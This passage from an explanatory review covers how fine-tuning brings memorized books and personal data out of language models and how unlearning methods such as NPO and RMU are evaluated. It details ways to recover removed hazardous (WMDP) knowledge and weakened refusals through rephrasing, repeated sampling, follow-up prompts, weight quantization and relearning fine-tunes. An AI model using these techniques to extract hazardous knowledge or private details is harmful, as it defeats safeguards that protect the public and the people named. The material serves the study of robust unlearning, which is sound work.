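Neither control does what Cooper asked for. When a model writes from a summary of one book and the researchers score the answer against another, the prompt can't leak the second book's names, events or phrases, so any effect of leakage would add to the 11.1%. Measuring that effect still requires books the model hasn't seen, with summaries of those same books as prompts.

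*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also addresses leakage by testing whether summaries that shared more wording with an excerpt led to longer matches. They did not, and every correlation across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model was within 0.09 of zero. This is good evidence that leaked wording does not explain the long passages, but Cooper never claimed that it did. The test used only the longest match for each pair, so it provides very little evidence about the five-word matches that make up much of the coverage.

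Better evidence against leakage is that the models sometimes recited passages the prompt had not summarized, since a summary can hardly leak the exact wording of a page it does not describe. About 40% of GPT-4o's distinct matches of more than 20 words came from a part of the book that the prompt had not summarized, compared with 21% for Gemini and 14% for DeepSeek. In one case, the researchers gave DeepSeek a summary of a debate about dignity in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, and it recited a passage on the same theme from several pages later.

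The most useful addition is a breakdown of coverage by match length. In the tests on other authors' books, only 5.6% of the coverage lies in spans of more than 50 words, but such spans cover 68.9% of *Coraline*. Most of the headline coverage therefore fails the usual standard of evidence, even though some matches of between 37 and 50 words would meet it. The shorter matches may still reflect memorization, but the study cannot show how many do.

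The evidence supports the claim that a fine-tuned model can reproduce most of a book for *Coraline*, though with the pieces in no particular order, but there is almost no evidence for it with *The Client*. Cooper and colleagues found the same differences between books in open-weight models. The broader claim, that a model can withhold text it has stored and then reproduce it after training on something else, doesn't depend on how much of a book the model reproduces. GPT-4o's longest passage from any of the books grew from 26 words to 467 after fine-tuning, and neither side disputes that passages of that length are real.

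### Did the three models memorize the same text?

The researchers also claim that the three models had memorized nearly the same parts of the same books. The models' coverage scores were strongly correlated across books, with correlations of at least 0.90. The matched words from two different models also overlapped almost as much as those from two batches of answers from a single model.

The long passages give this some support, but less than they seem to. All three models worked from the same summaries, so any leaked names and phrases would produce matches at the same places in the book, as would common expressions. Cooper and colleagues measured longer passages and found large differences between open-weight models of similar size. Comparing the three fine-tuned models on long passages alone would be more convincing.

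To look for the source of the text, the researchers also searched two collections of web pages, each of about four trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages recovered from each book. On average, 61% of the passages had no exact copy there. The figure dropped to 26% when the researchers ignored differences in capitals and punctuation. Even 26% is too high, because it counts a passage from *Divergent* as missing when a web page in one collection contained it, broken up by stray formatting.

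Of the 81 books, 80 were also in at least one of two well-known pirated collections, so models may well have learned them from complete copies. But a developer who deleted every pirated file would still have much of this text in its web data.

### Personal details that come back

Fine-tuning can also bring out personal details. *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT’s Model* (2023) links the extraction of information about *New York Times* employees to the fine-tuning interface that OpenAI opened for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. The article is a journalist's account of an early experiment on a model that OpenAI replaced long ago.

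Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues studied the effect more systematically in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025). They found that training a model on text containing some people's details could make it reproduce other people's details, which it had seen earlier in training but had not reproduced before. They also found that a model trained without some people's information could become more likely to memorize someone else's.

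Training on some people's contact details led models to reveal other people's, much as training on one novelist's work led them to reproduce text by other novelists in the book experiments. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customer list may unintentionally make it more likely to give out strangers' phone numbers, including numbers that people had asked the original developer to remove.

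These findings cover fine-tuning on related material, and do not show that fine-tuning on unrelated text, such as recipes, would make a model reveal phone numbers. Testers also have to allow for correct guesses, because training on a list of email addresses teaches a model the usual patterns, which helps it guess addresses it has not memorized.

### Refusals of dangerous requests

Trained refusals of dangerous requests weaken in a similar way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues broke down GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less, which fits the later warning in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. In these cases, as with the novels, further training changes which text a model withholds, and a developer who relied on that withholding has no other protection in the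 weights. The evidence is harder to interpret than with the novels, though, because a model that stops refusing questions about viruses may still give poor answers.

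## How unlearning methods work and how they fare without retraining

As far as anyone knows, the chatbots in the fine-tuning experiments had only learned to withhold text. Most unlearning methods, which are meant to take it out of the weights, are themselves a kind of fine-tuning. The developer supplies a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$, and a program adjusts the weights $\theta$ in small steps to minimize

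$$\ell_f(\theta;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it still does well on the retain set. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

### Making the text less probable

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model continues the prompt $x$ with the text $y$, the forget loss is

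$$\ell_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This loss has no minimum. Cutting a passage's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss as much as cutting it from near-certainty to one in a thousand. Training therefore keeps changing the model long after it has stopped reciting the passage, and can ruin its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, used gradient ascent alone on the Harry Potter novels. The model stopped reciting them, but its score on related material it was supposed to keep also fell to zero.

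Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. In the same experiments, the score on the retained material fell from 67 out of 100 before unlearning to 44 after. Another version penalizes changes to the model's original predictions on the retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. It comes from a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps only the worse answers and treats every text in the forget set as one of them. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model's probability, the loss is

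$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's greater stability to that lower bound. The formula also weakens NPO's push on a text as the text becomes less probable. If $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its original one, the push is $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$ times as strong as gradient ascent's. At the start $r=1$, and the two methods push equally hard. Once every token in a 50-token passage has become half as probable, $r=2^{-50}$, and with $\beta=0.1$ NPO's push is about 6% as strong as gradient ascent's.

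### Teaching a substitute answer

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter by training it to give different responses. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" copy favors Harry Potter words even more than the original does, so the words whose scores rise are the ones tied to the books.
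2. Replace the books' distinctive names and expressions with ordinary ones, and record what the original model predicts for the resulting generic story.
3. Combine the two into a substitute prediction for each token, by lowering the score of every token that the reinforced copy favors.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the books, with the substitutes as the correct answers.

If $v$ stands for the scores a model gives to the possible next tokens, the combination in step 3 is

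$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

After unlearning, for example, a model given "Harry Potter studies" should no longer favor "magic" or "wizardry" as the next word. Other methods simply train the model to answer "I don't know", which makes them hard to distinguish from trained refusals.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

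RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next as it processes a prompt. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to remove hazardous knowledge. The program draws a random vector $u$ and scales it by a constant $c$. It then trains the weights so that hazardous text produces activations close to $cu$ at one chosen layer, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before:

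$$\ell_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\lVert M_\theta(x)-M_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at that layer in the model being trained, and $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the activation at the same layer in the original model. The later layers receive much the same noise for any hazardous question. For this to work, the earlier layers must still distinguish hazardous text from other text, so the method could leave the knowledge in place and only block access to it.

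### What counts as success

TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), simulates removal requests from private individuals. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. As *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) explains, the tester first fine-tunes a model on all the authors and then has it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors appear nowhere else, the tester can make a reference model that has never seen the deleted ones with little compute. Unlearning succeeds if the model behaves like the reference model and still correctly answers questions about the other authors and general facts. Maini and colleagues found no effective method, but within months *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting 1% of the authors.

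*MUSE* (2024) uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and has three separate scores for forgetting:

- The verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the original wording.
- The knowledge score measures how well the model answers questions about the content.
- The membership score measures whether a tester can detect that the text was in the training data, compared with a retrained model. The ideal is zero, because a model that finds a text suspiciously improbable gives it away too.

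A fourth score covers the knowledge that the model should keep.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), about 1,270 are on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so unlearning succeeds if the model scores near 25%, as it would by guessing, and loses little on a general test such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

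The two legal benchmarks test knowledge of specific text. MUSE's instructions for writing questions require that each one be answerable only from the given excerpt, so the unlearning method receives the same text that the test covers. For WMDP, which tests knowledge of a field, the method receives a sample of writing on biosecurity and has to lower scores on questions that many other documents could answer.

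The benchmarks also differ in how the content gets into the model. TOFU and MUSE add it by fine-tuning just before the unlearning, whereas a model tested on WMDP learned the subject in its original training. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve methods in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* and found that this fine-tuning alone made models substantially worse at following instructions. This is partly why they chose WMDP for their main tests.

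### Plain questions about Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich wrote that adversarial probing would be the best test of their model, and published the model so that others could try. Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). The unlearning held up well on Eldan and Russinovich's "familiarity" measure, for which GPT-4 judges how much Harry Potter material appears when the model continues a passage. But the model still answered Harry Potter questions, and represented the subject in its internal activity, about as well as the original did. It had also lost knowledge in related areas that it was supposed to keep.

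A model retrained without the novels would still learn who Harry's friends are from reviews and fan sites, so a model could score well on the quiz even if the books had been removed. Eldan and Russinovich similarly suspected that the leftover knowledge they found came from things their forget set did not cover, such as merchandise and the theme park. But this doesn't explain why the score hardly changed, since removing what the model learned from seven novels should have made it get more questions wrong.

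### Rephrased questions and worked examples

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU on WMDP. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The researchers reworded the questions, translated them, or preceded them with five answered questions on another subject. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, with the most effective variant in each case.

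| Method and subject | Correct, plain question | Correct, best variant | Correct when the model gave an answer, plain → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, biology | 3.0% | 37.4% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| LLMU, cybersecurity | 1.0% | 17.8% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| RMU, biology | 10.8% | 21.3% | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 6.0% | 16.4% | 33.6% → 27.4% |

The original model scored 71.0% on biology and 46.6% on cybersecurity. Both of the more than tenfold increases are for LLMU on translated questions, and both start from scores far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the unlearned model rarely picked an option. Based on the figures in the first row, it answered about 5% of the plain biology questions and about 77% of the translated ones. Translation therefore got the model to answer much more often, but its answers were no more accurate than before.

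LLMU's model answered few of the plain biology questions, but it was already right on 59% of those it did answer. This suggests that the method had mostly stopped it from answering, though those few questions may have been easy. RMU's model scored close to chance even when it answered, so these tests recovered little from it.

RMU did worse when Doshi and Stickland tried to remove all biology knowledge from Llama 3, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Adding five answered jurisprudence questions to the prompt raised the model's biology score from 13.6% to 37.6%, compared with 69.6% before unlearning. The examples contained no biology, so they could not have taught the model the answers.

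### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmark scores come from a single answer in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so they can miss what repeated sampling would bring out. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found this with the Harry Potter model. It appeared to know nothing on the single-answer test, perhaps because they used different questions from Lynch and colleagues. Under repeated sampling it gave correct answers again. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on its chance of leaking the answer was over 10%. The true chance may be lower, since an upper limit depends on the number of samples as well as the number of leaks. (If 1,000 samples contain no leak, the 95% limit is still about 0.3%.)

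Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how fast leaks accumulate. If $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th answer to a question, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, their measure is the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

On TOFU, each answer was scored as either right or wrong, so the measure is the share of questions the model gets right at least once.

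| Model (Llama 3.2 1B, TOFU) | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the deleted authors | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. That conclusion is less dramatic in light of the second row, where a model that never read about these authors still got 62% of the questions right within 128 attempts. It could do this because a question about, say, an author's field has a limited number of plausible answers. After NPO, the model scored about halfway between that model and the original.

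The same thing happens in one of their examples from the MUSE news articles. The question is which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. The NPO model produced that answer within 64 attempts, but so did the model retrained without the article.

RULE collects the leaking answers during unlearning and adds them to the forget set. Its score of 4.1% is far below what the never-trained model gets by chance. The RULE model must therefore be avoiding the correct answers, and in principle someone could work out those answers from what it avoids. RULE fails by the retraining and information standards, although it may satisfy a person who only wants to keep strangers from getting his details.

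On WMDP's biology questions, RMU's score also rose with more samples. This means little for multiple choice, since random guessing gets at least one right answer in eight attempts 90% of the time. More convincingly, RMU also leaked more when the model answered in its own words and another model graded the answers, although the grading gave partial credit for relevant information that did not support the correct answer. NPO's score stayed at about 26%, but its model was writing gibberish.

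How much leaked depended mostly on top-p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens. With a low top-p, extra attempts on TOFU revealed almost nothing more. A company can lock this setting for its own chatbot, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it. Often only the first revealing token is improbable, and once it comes up by chance, the model completes the rest of the answer with high confidence.

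### Asking the model to reconsider

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested ordinary follow-up messages on WMDP. In one test, they asked the model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it was right. In another, they told the model when its answer was wrong and removed the option it had picked. The results below are for Llama 3 8B on the biology questions.

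| Model | First answer | Asked to reconsider | Told it was wrong, option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.1% |
| Gradient difference | 25.7% | 48.0% | 75.3% |
| NPO with training on a retain set | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 53.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The last column makes unlearning look less effective than it was, because guessing alone would score 50%, with a quarter of the questions right at first and then a third of the rest. Asking the model to reconsider is the cleaner test, since it gives the model no information. It roughly doubled the scores for gradient difference and NPO, which shows that their models had kept much of the knowledge.

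The unlearned models had also lost most of their general knowledge. The original model scored 57% on MMLU, compared with 27% after gradient difference and 30% after NPO. A developer would not release models this damaged, so these results are a poor guide to what would remain in a model after more careful use of NPO.

RMU kept an MMLU score of 55% and scored close to chance on the hazard questions. Pan and Wang suspect this reflects rigidity more than erasure, because the RMU model changed its answer only 18% of the time when told it was wrong, while the original model nearly always did. The scrambling also spread to subjects it was meant to leave alone, which single questions don't reveal. The RMU model's MMLU score dropped to 23% after a conversation containing questions from the hazardous field, compared with 61% after a conversation about sociology.

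### Rounding the weights

People who run open-weight models often round the weights to save memory, a process called quantization. With $N$ bits per weight, a common rule is

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a block of weights whose largest value is 200. With 4 bits, the step $\Delta$ is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to zero and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.6, and the change survives.

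Unlearning usually makes small changes, because large ones damage the model. MUSE's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, peaks at one thirtieth of the rate Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected 4-bit rounding to bring the content back, and on the Harry Potter novels it did:

| Model | Verbatim score | Verbatim score after 4-bit rounding | Retained knowledge before rounding |
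|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO with training on a retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 |

Models unlearned with methods that tried to protect their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the content before rounding and 83% after. Rounding to 8 bits, by contrast, made little difference. Gradient ascent alone passed the test, but only because it had ruined the model.

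This is unusually good evidence that the novels were still in the weights, because rounding, unlike fine-tuning, gives the model nothing new to learn from.

The knowledge scores are weaker evidence that rounding undoes unlearning. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test on the novels, rounding raised NPO's knowledge score from 2.1 to 30.3, close to the 28.9 scored by the model that Zhang and colleagues retrained without the novels. The retrained model's score is the proper target, so NPO had been well below it before rounding.

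Several teams have since designed methods to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues themselves used a higher learning rate on only the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. After rounding, this lowered the verbatim score for gradient ascent with a penalty from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the retained-knowledge score from 51 to 36. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten content on MUSE or WMDP at 4 bits, with some loss of general ability. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had a verbatim score of 0.9 on the novels after rounding, compared with 14.0 for a retrained model. Its knowledge score on the news articles rose by 9 points but stayed below the retrained model's. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a substantial gain in robustness from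 changing only about 0.1% of the weights. Developers can therefore now largely fix this weakness, but passing the test shows only that the changes to the model were large enough, or well enough placed, to survive rounding.

Fan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding did not raise scores on WMDP, so there was little to fix. NPO scored 28% before and after rounding, and RMU went from 27% to 26%.

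### Which methods do best now

Fan and colleagues ranked their twelve methods on WMDP's biology questions, using Llama 3 8B. The models answered both by multiple choice and in their own words, and a separate program checked whether each written answer implied the correct one. The original model's written answers passed this check on 70% of the questions, compared with 2% for NPO, 16% for RMU, and between 7% and 24% for the better refusal-based methods.

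By that measure alone NPO beats RMU easily, but its model had largely lost the ability to write, and answered one question by repeating a meaningless string. The researchers repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Score on Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, multiple choice (lower is better) | 36% | 32% |
| Hazard questions, own words (lower is better) | 28% | 34% |
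| MMLU, multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| School mathematics problems, written answers | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 14% | 45% |

RMU came first overall when Fan and colleagues averaged the ranks for forgetting and for retained ability. SimNPO, a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, was the best of the methods that make text less probable. Judged on multiple-choice scores alone, the two methods look equally good.

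The ranking changes when someone attacks the model. Methods like RMU were generally weaker than NPO and its relatives against prompts optimized by a program to recover the knowledge, possibly because NPO-type methods leave the model barely able to write, so there is little to recover. Methods that build defenses against tampering into training did better on most attacks. One of them, TAR, reduced correct written answers to hazard questions to zero, but it damaged the model's other writing much more than RMU did. RMU is therefore a reasonable choice for a closed chatbot, while an open-weight developer has to weigh protection against usefulness. Fan and colleagues' ranking does not cover books or personal data, which they leave for later work.

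### Books and hazards, test by test

| Test | Specific text or invented persons | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | The Harry Potter model did about as well as the original | RMU and NPO scored close to guessing |
| Rewording, translation, examples | Lynch and colleagues extracted more than the baseline amount | LLMU rose to 37% on biology; RMU stayed near or below guessing |
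| Repeated sampling | NPO leaked more than a never-trained model, which also "leaked" | RMU leaked more with more samples; NPO wrote gibberish |
| Follow-up messages | No comparable test | NPO's score doubled; RMU's did not change |
| 4-bit rounding | Verbatim text returned with several older methods | No increase for NPO or RMU |

Most rows in this table compare different methods on different models, which weakens the evidence that hazardous knowledge is better hidden. The same researchers ran the same test on both kinds of content only for sampling and rounding. On WMDP, a model that has lost some of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions scores the same 25% as one with no knowledge of biology.

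The rounding result is the clearest difference, and it may have little to do with the subject matter. Rounding erases small changes to the weights, and the methods probably made larger ones on WMDP. After NPO unlearning on WMDP, the model scored 46% on MMLU, against 60% after RMU, which suggests that NPO changed the weights heavily. MUSE's content had also been added to the model recently, so a method may need only a slight adjustment to hide it.

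None of the three benchmarks tests the case of a novelist whose book was in the original training data. The model learned her book during its original training, as it learned biology, but she will judge the result by whether it recites her sentences. Eldan and Russinovich's experiment comes closest, since Llama 2 knew Harry Potter before they began. Their model still answered plain questions about him after unlearning. All of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. Larger models memorize more, so the novelist has no reason to expect better results from them.

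## Retraining tests on models that were unlearned

In a relearning test, the tester trains an unlearned model a little further and then prompts it for the removed content. The procedure resembles the fine-tuning that made chatbots recite novels, but here a developer has already tried to remove the content, so recovering it counts against the unlearning method.

Retraining can also teach a model the content it is being tested on, which makes the results hard to interpret. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point to an earlier test in which Lynch and colleagues retrained the unlearned Harry Potter model on the first three novels. Those books answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. Even a model that had lost the novels would learn these answers from the retraining text and appear to have remembered them.

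The speed at which content returns is not enough to show whether it was removed. If a model recovers the facts after 100 training steps, the tester also needs to know how many steps a model that never held them would have taken. Deeb and Roger object that there is usually no reliable figure for this. Some defences also slow down all training on a subject, which could make hidden content look removed.

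To avoid reteaching the answers they test for, researchers have retrained unlearned models on related text that lacks those answers, on unrelated text, or on some of the removed facts while testing the models on others.

### Related text without the answers

Hu and colleagues used the same procedure to test unlearning of Harry Potter, TOFU's fictional authors, and the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. They applied unlearning to a model, trained it on related text that did not contain the targeted content, and then asked it for that content. Where they could, they also used the same text to train a model that had never learned the content.

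| Removed content | Retraining text | After retraining | Same text, model without the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name Hermione Granger | Harry Potter passages, minus every sentence with either name | Over 70% correct at best | No figure given |
| Wording of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* | General facts about the three main characters | Much closer to the original wording after gradient ascent or NPO | No gain (overlap score of 0.14 before and after) |
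| Book titles by ten invented authors | Facts that name only one other book per author | Over 70% correct at best | 0% correct |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | General articles on things the questions mention | Rated 5.2 out of 10, against 1.7 after unlearning and 5.9 originally | No such model |

The last column matters most. Nobody can work out an invented author's other titles from one title, and the model without the content never produced them, so the unlearned model must still have contained them. In one case it answered "The Whispering Heart" when the title was "The Whisper of Hearts". The researchers counted that as a failure, though the answer is too close to the real title to be a random guess.

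The Harry Potter result is the closest one here to the novelist's complaint. After retraining on about 1,000 words of general description written by GPT-4, the model completed one sentence from the novel with the correct 18 words. In another case it reproduced text from the wrong part of the excerpt.

The WMDP result has no equivalent control because the models learned biology in their original training, and no copy without that knowledge exists. Hu and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to remove answers from the retraining text. They also tested different retraining texts on a model that scored 24.7% on the multiple-choice questions after gradient ascent. Gibberish left the score at 25.1%, while related text raised it to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German. Some of the gain from related text could come from background knowledge that makes wrong options easier to rule out, but the gain is large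 for retraining on general articles.

Recovery also depended on how thorough the unlearning was. The 70% figures come from models that had been only lightly unlearned. After 30 steps of unlearning on TOFU, 30 steps of retraining recovered titles for 40% of the authors, but 60 steps recovered them for only 20%, because the model had begun to overfit the new text. A tester who checks only at the end of retraining could miss the peak.

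RMU, the method that scrambles activations, behaved differently from the others. Retraining raised the model's multiple-choice score from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but its written answers still scored only 2.2 out of 10 and mostly repeated the same token. When the researchers set the scrambled layer to zero before retraining, the written score rose to 4.8. The scrambled layer had been blocking knowledge stored elsewhere in the model. Someone who didn't know which layer to reset would find it harder to recover the written answers.

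A small experiment with lists of first names suggests why retraining on related text can restore unlearned content. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Anthony" and "Mark" often appeared together, unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on text that contained "Anthony" but never "Mark". When the pair had appeared seven times, the model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" on every prompt. With three appearances it did so on 23% of prompts, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names improbable without removing the association between them. If the same holds for real text, retraining should restore a frequently repeated quotation more readily than a phone number that appeared once beside a name.

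### Text about something else

Unrelated text can't teach a model the answers, so if retraining on it brings them back, the recovery is easier to attribute to knowledge the model still had. Łucki, Wei and colleagues studied hazardous knowledge this way in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study as showing that even training on unrelated topics could bring back what a model was supposed to have lost. Doshi and Stickland also found that training on unrelated text almost completely restored their unlearned models' scores.

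This seems to conflict with Hu's result, in which retraining the WMDP model on gibberish recovered nothing. Yoon and colleagues think subject matter is the wrong thing to look at. They re-examined the BLUR benchmark, which had ranked retraining texts by how close they were to the removed topic and found that closer texts recovered more. The closer texts were also longer, so the models had trained on them for more steps. When Yoon's team used equal numbers of steps and scored each model at its best point, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, retraining on the filler text "Lorem ipsum" recovered about as much as retraining on a description of Harry.

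Their own explanation is sentence structure. They measured it with the number of single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one string into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

In one test on the TOFU benchmark, researchers made a model unlearn ten authors, then retrained it to try to recover their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. The second set's similarity to the test questions was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set recovered none of the names, however long it lasted, while retraining on the second recovered them within a few steps.

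This seems to happen because much of the unlearning affects the wrong words. Each removed answer began with a stock phrase, "The full name of the author is", and gradient ascent suppressed that phrase more strongly than the name after it. Retraining on any text with the same phrasing restores the phrase, and the model then produces the name. When Yoon and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer into the prompt, the unlearned model supplied the name without retraining.

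The researchers found a similar effect with knowledge from original training. Retraining on quiz questions about Frodo, Sherlock Holmes and *Star Wars* restored Llama 2's answers to Harry Potter questions, while a description of Harry that contained half the answers did little. Some scores ended up higher than before unlearning, which suggests they may overstate how much knowledge returned, because retraining on quiz answers also teaches a model to write better ones. A test on a biochemistry article is less prone to this problem. The researchers kept the article's sentences but replaced the key terms with irrelevant words such as "caravans" and "kayaks". About 24 training steps on the altered text almost fully restored what the model had known, though they checked with only five questions.

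Screening fine-tuning uploads for the names of people who asked for deletion would not prevent this, because a list of other people's names in the same format would look like any customer database.

### Some removed facts for training, others for testing

Deeb and Roger let the attacker have most of the removed facts. They used sets of 785 facts chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess when *Pac-Man* came out. They unlearned all the facts in a set, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the remaining 157. If the retrained model can answer questions about those 157 facts, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

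They used Llama 3 8B and four kinds of facts:

- the years of major 20th-century events
- school and university subjects from MMLU, grouped so that the subjects used for retraining shared little with the subject used for testing
- WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, after strict removal of duplicates and of questions that tested skills
- randomly generated birth years for randomly generated names, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965"

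The model had learned the first three kinds of facts in its original training, but the researchers had to add the birthdays by fine-tuning. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as four-option questions, so that a method could not pass by disrupting only one format. The methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The researchers chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on what it should keep by at most 5%. They then retrained it for six passes over the 628 facts and reported results for the learning rate that recovered the most.

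For all three kinds of fact from original training, every method left at least 88% recoverable, a bad result for methods that had done reasonably well on plain questions. Retraining still brought back most of the years even when the researchers let RMU damage the model until its accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, so the need to protect other abilities does not explain the failure.

To check whether the test would detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the birthdays remained. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They also tested a model that its developers had treated to resist harmful fine-tuning. Once they had searched longer for good training settings, it recovered as much as the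 untreated model learned.

### Calculating a recovery rate

The 88% is a recovery rate, which compares two models after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The denominator uses the retrained original because retraining may also improve a model's way of answering multiple-choice questions, and that improvement should cancel out.

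Guessing does not cancel out. A model that knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will score $A=k+(1-k)/4$. Solving for $k$ in both models gives a corrected rate:

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-0.25}{A_{\text{original}}-0.25}$$

Suppose the original model scores 80% after retraining. The other figures below are invented too.

| Unlearned model after retraining | Plain recovery rate | Corrected for guessing |
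|---|---|---|
| 72% | 90% | 85% |
| 30% | 38% | 9% |
| 25% | 31% | 0% |

In the last row, the model retains none of the facts, but the plain rate is still 31%. The correction makes little difference when an unlearning method has failed. For example, with the same hypothetical original model, a plain rate of 88% becomes 83%. When the plain rate is low, as it is for the birthdays, the correction completely changes how the result should be interpreted.

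### Facts that researchers added themselves

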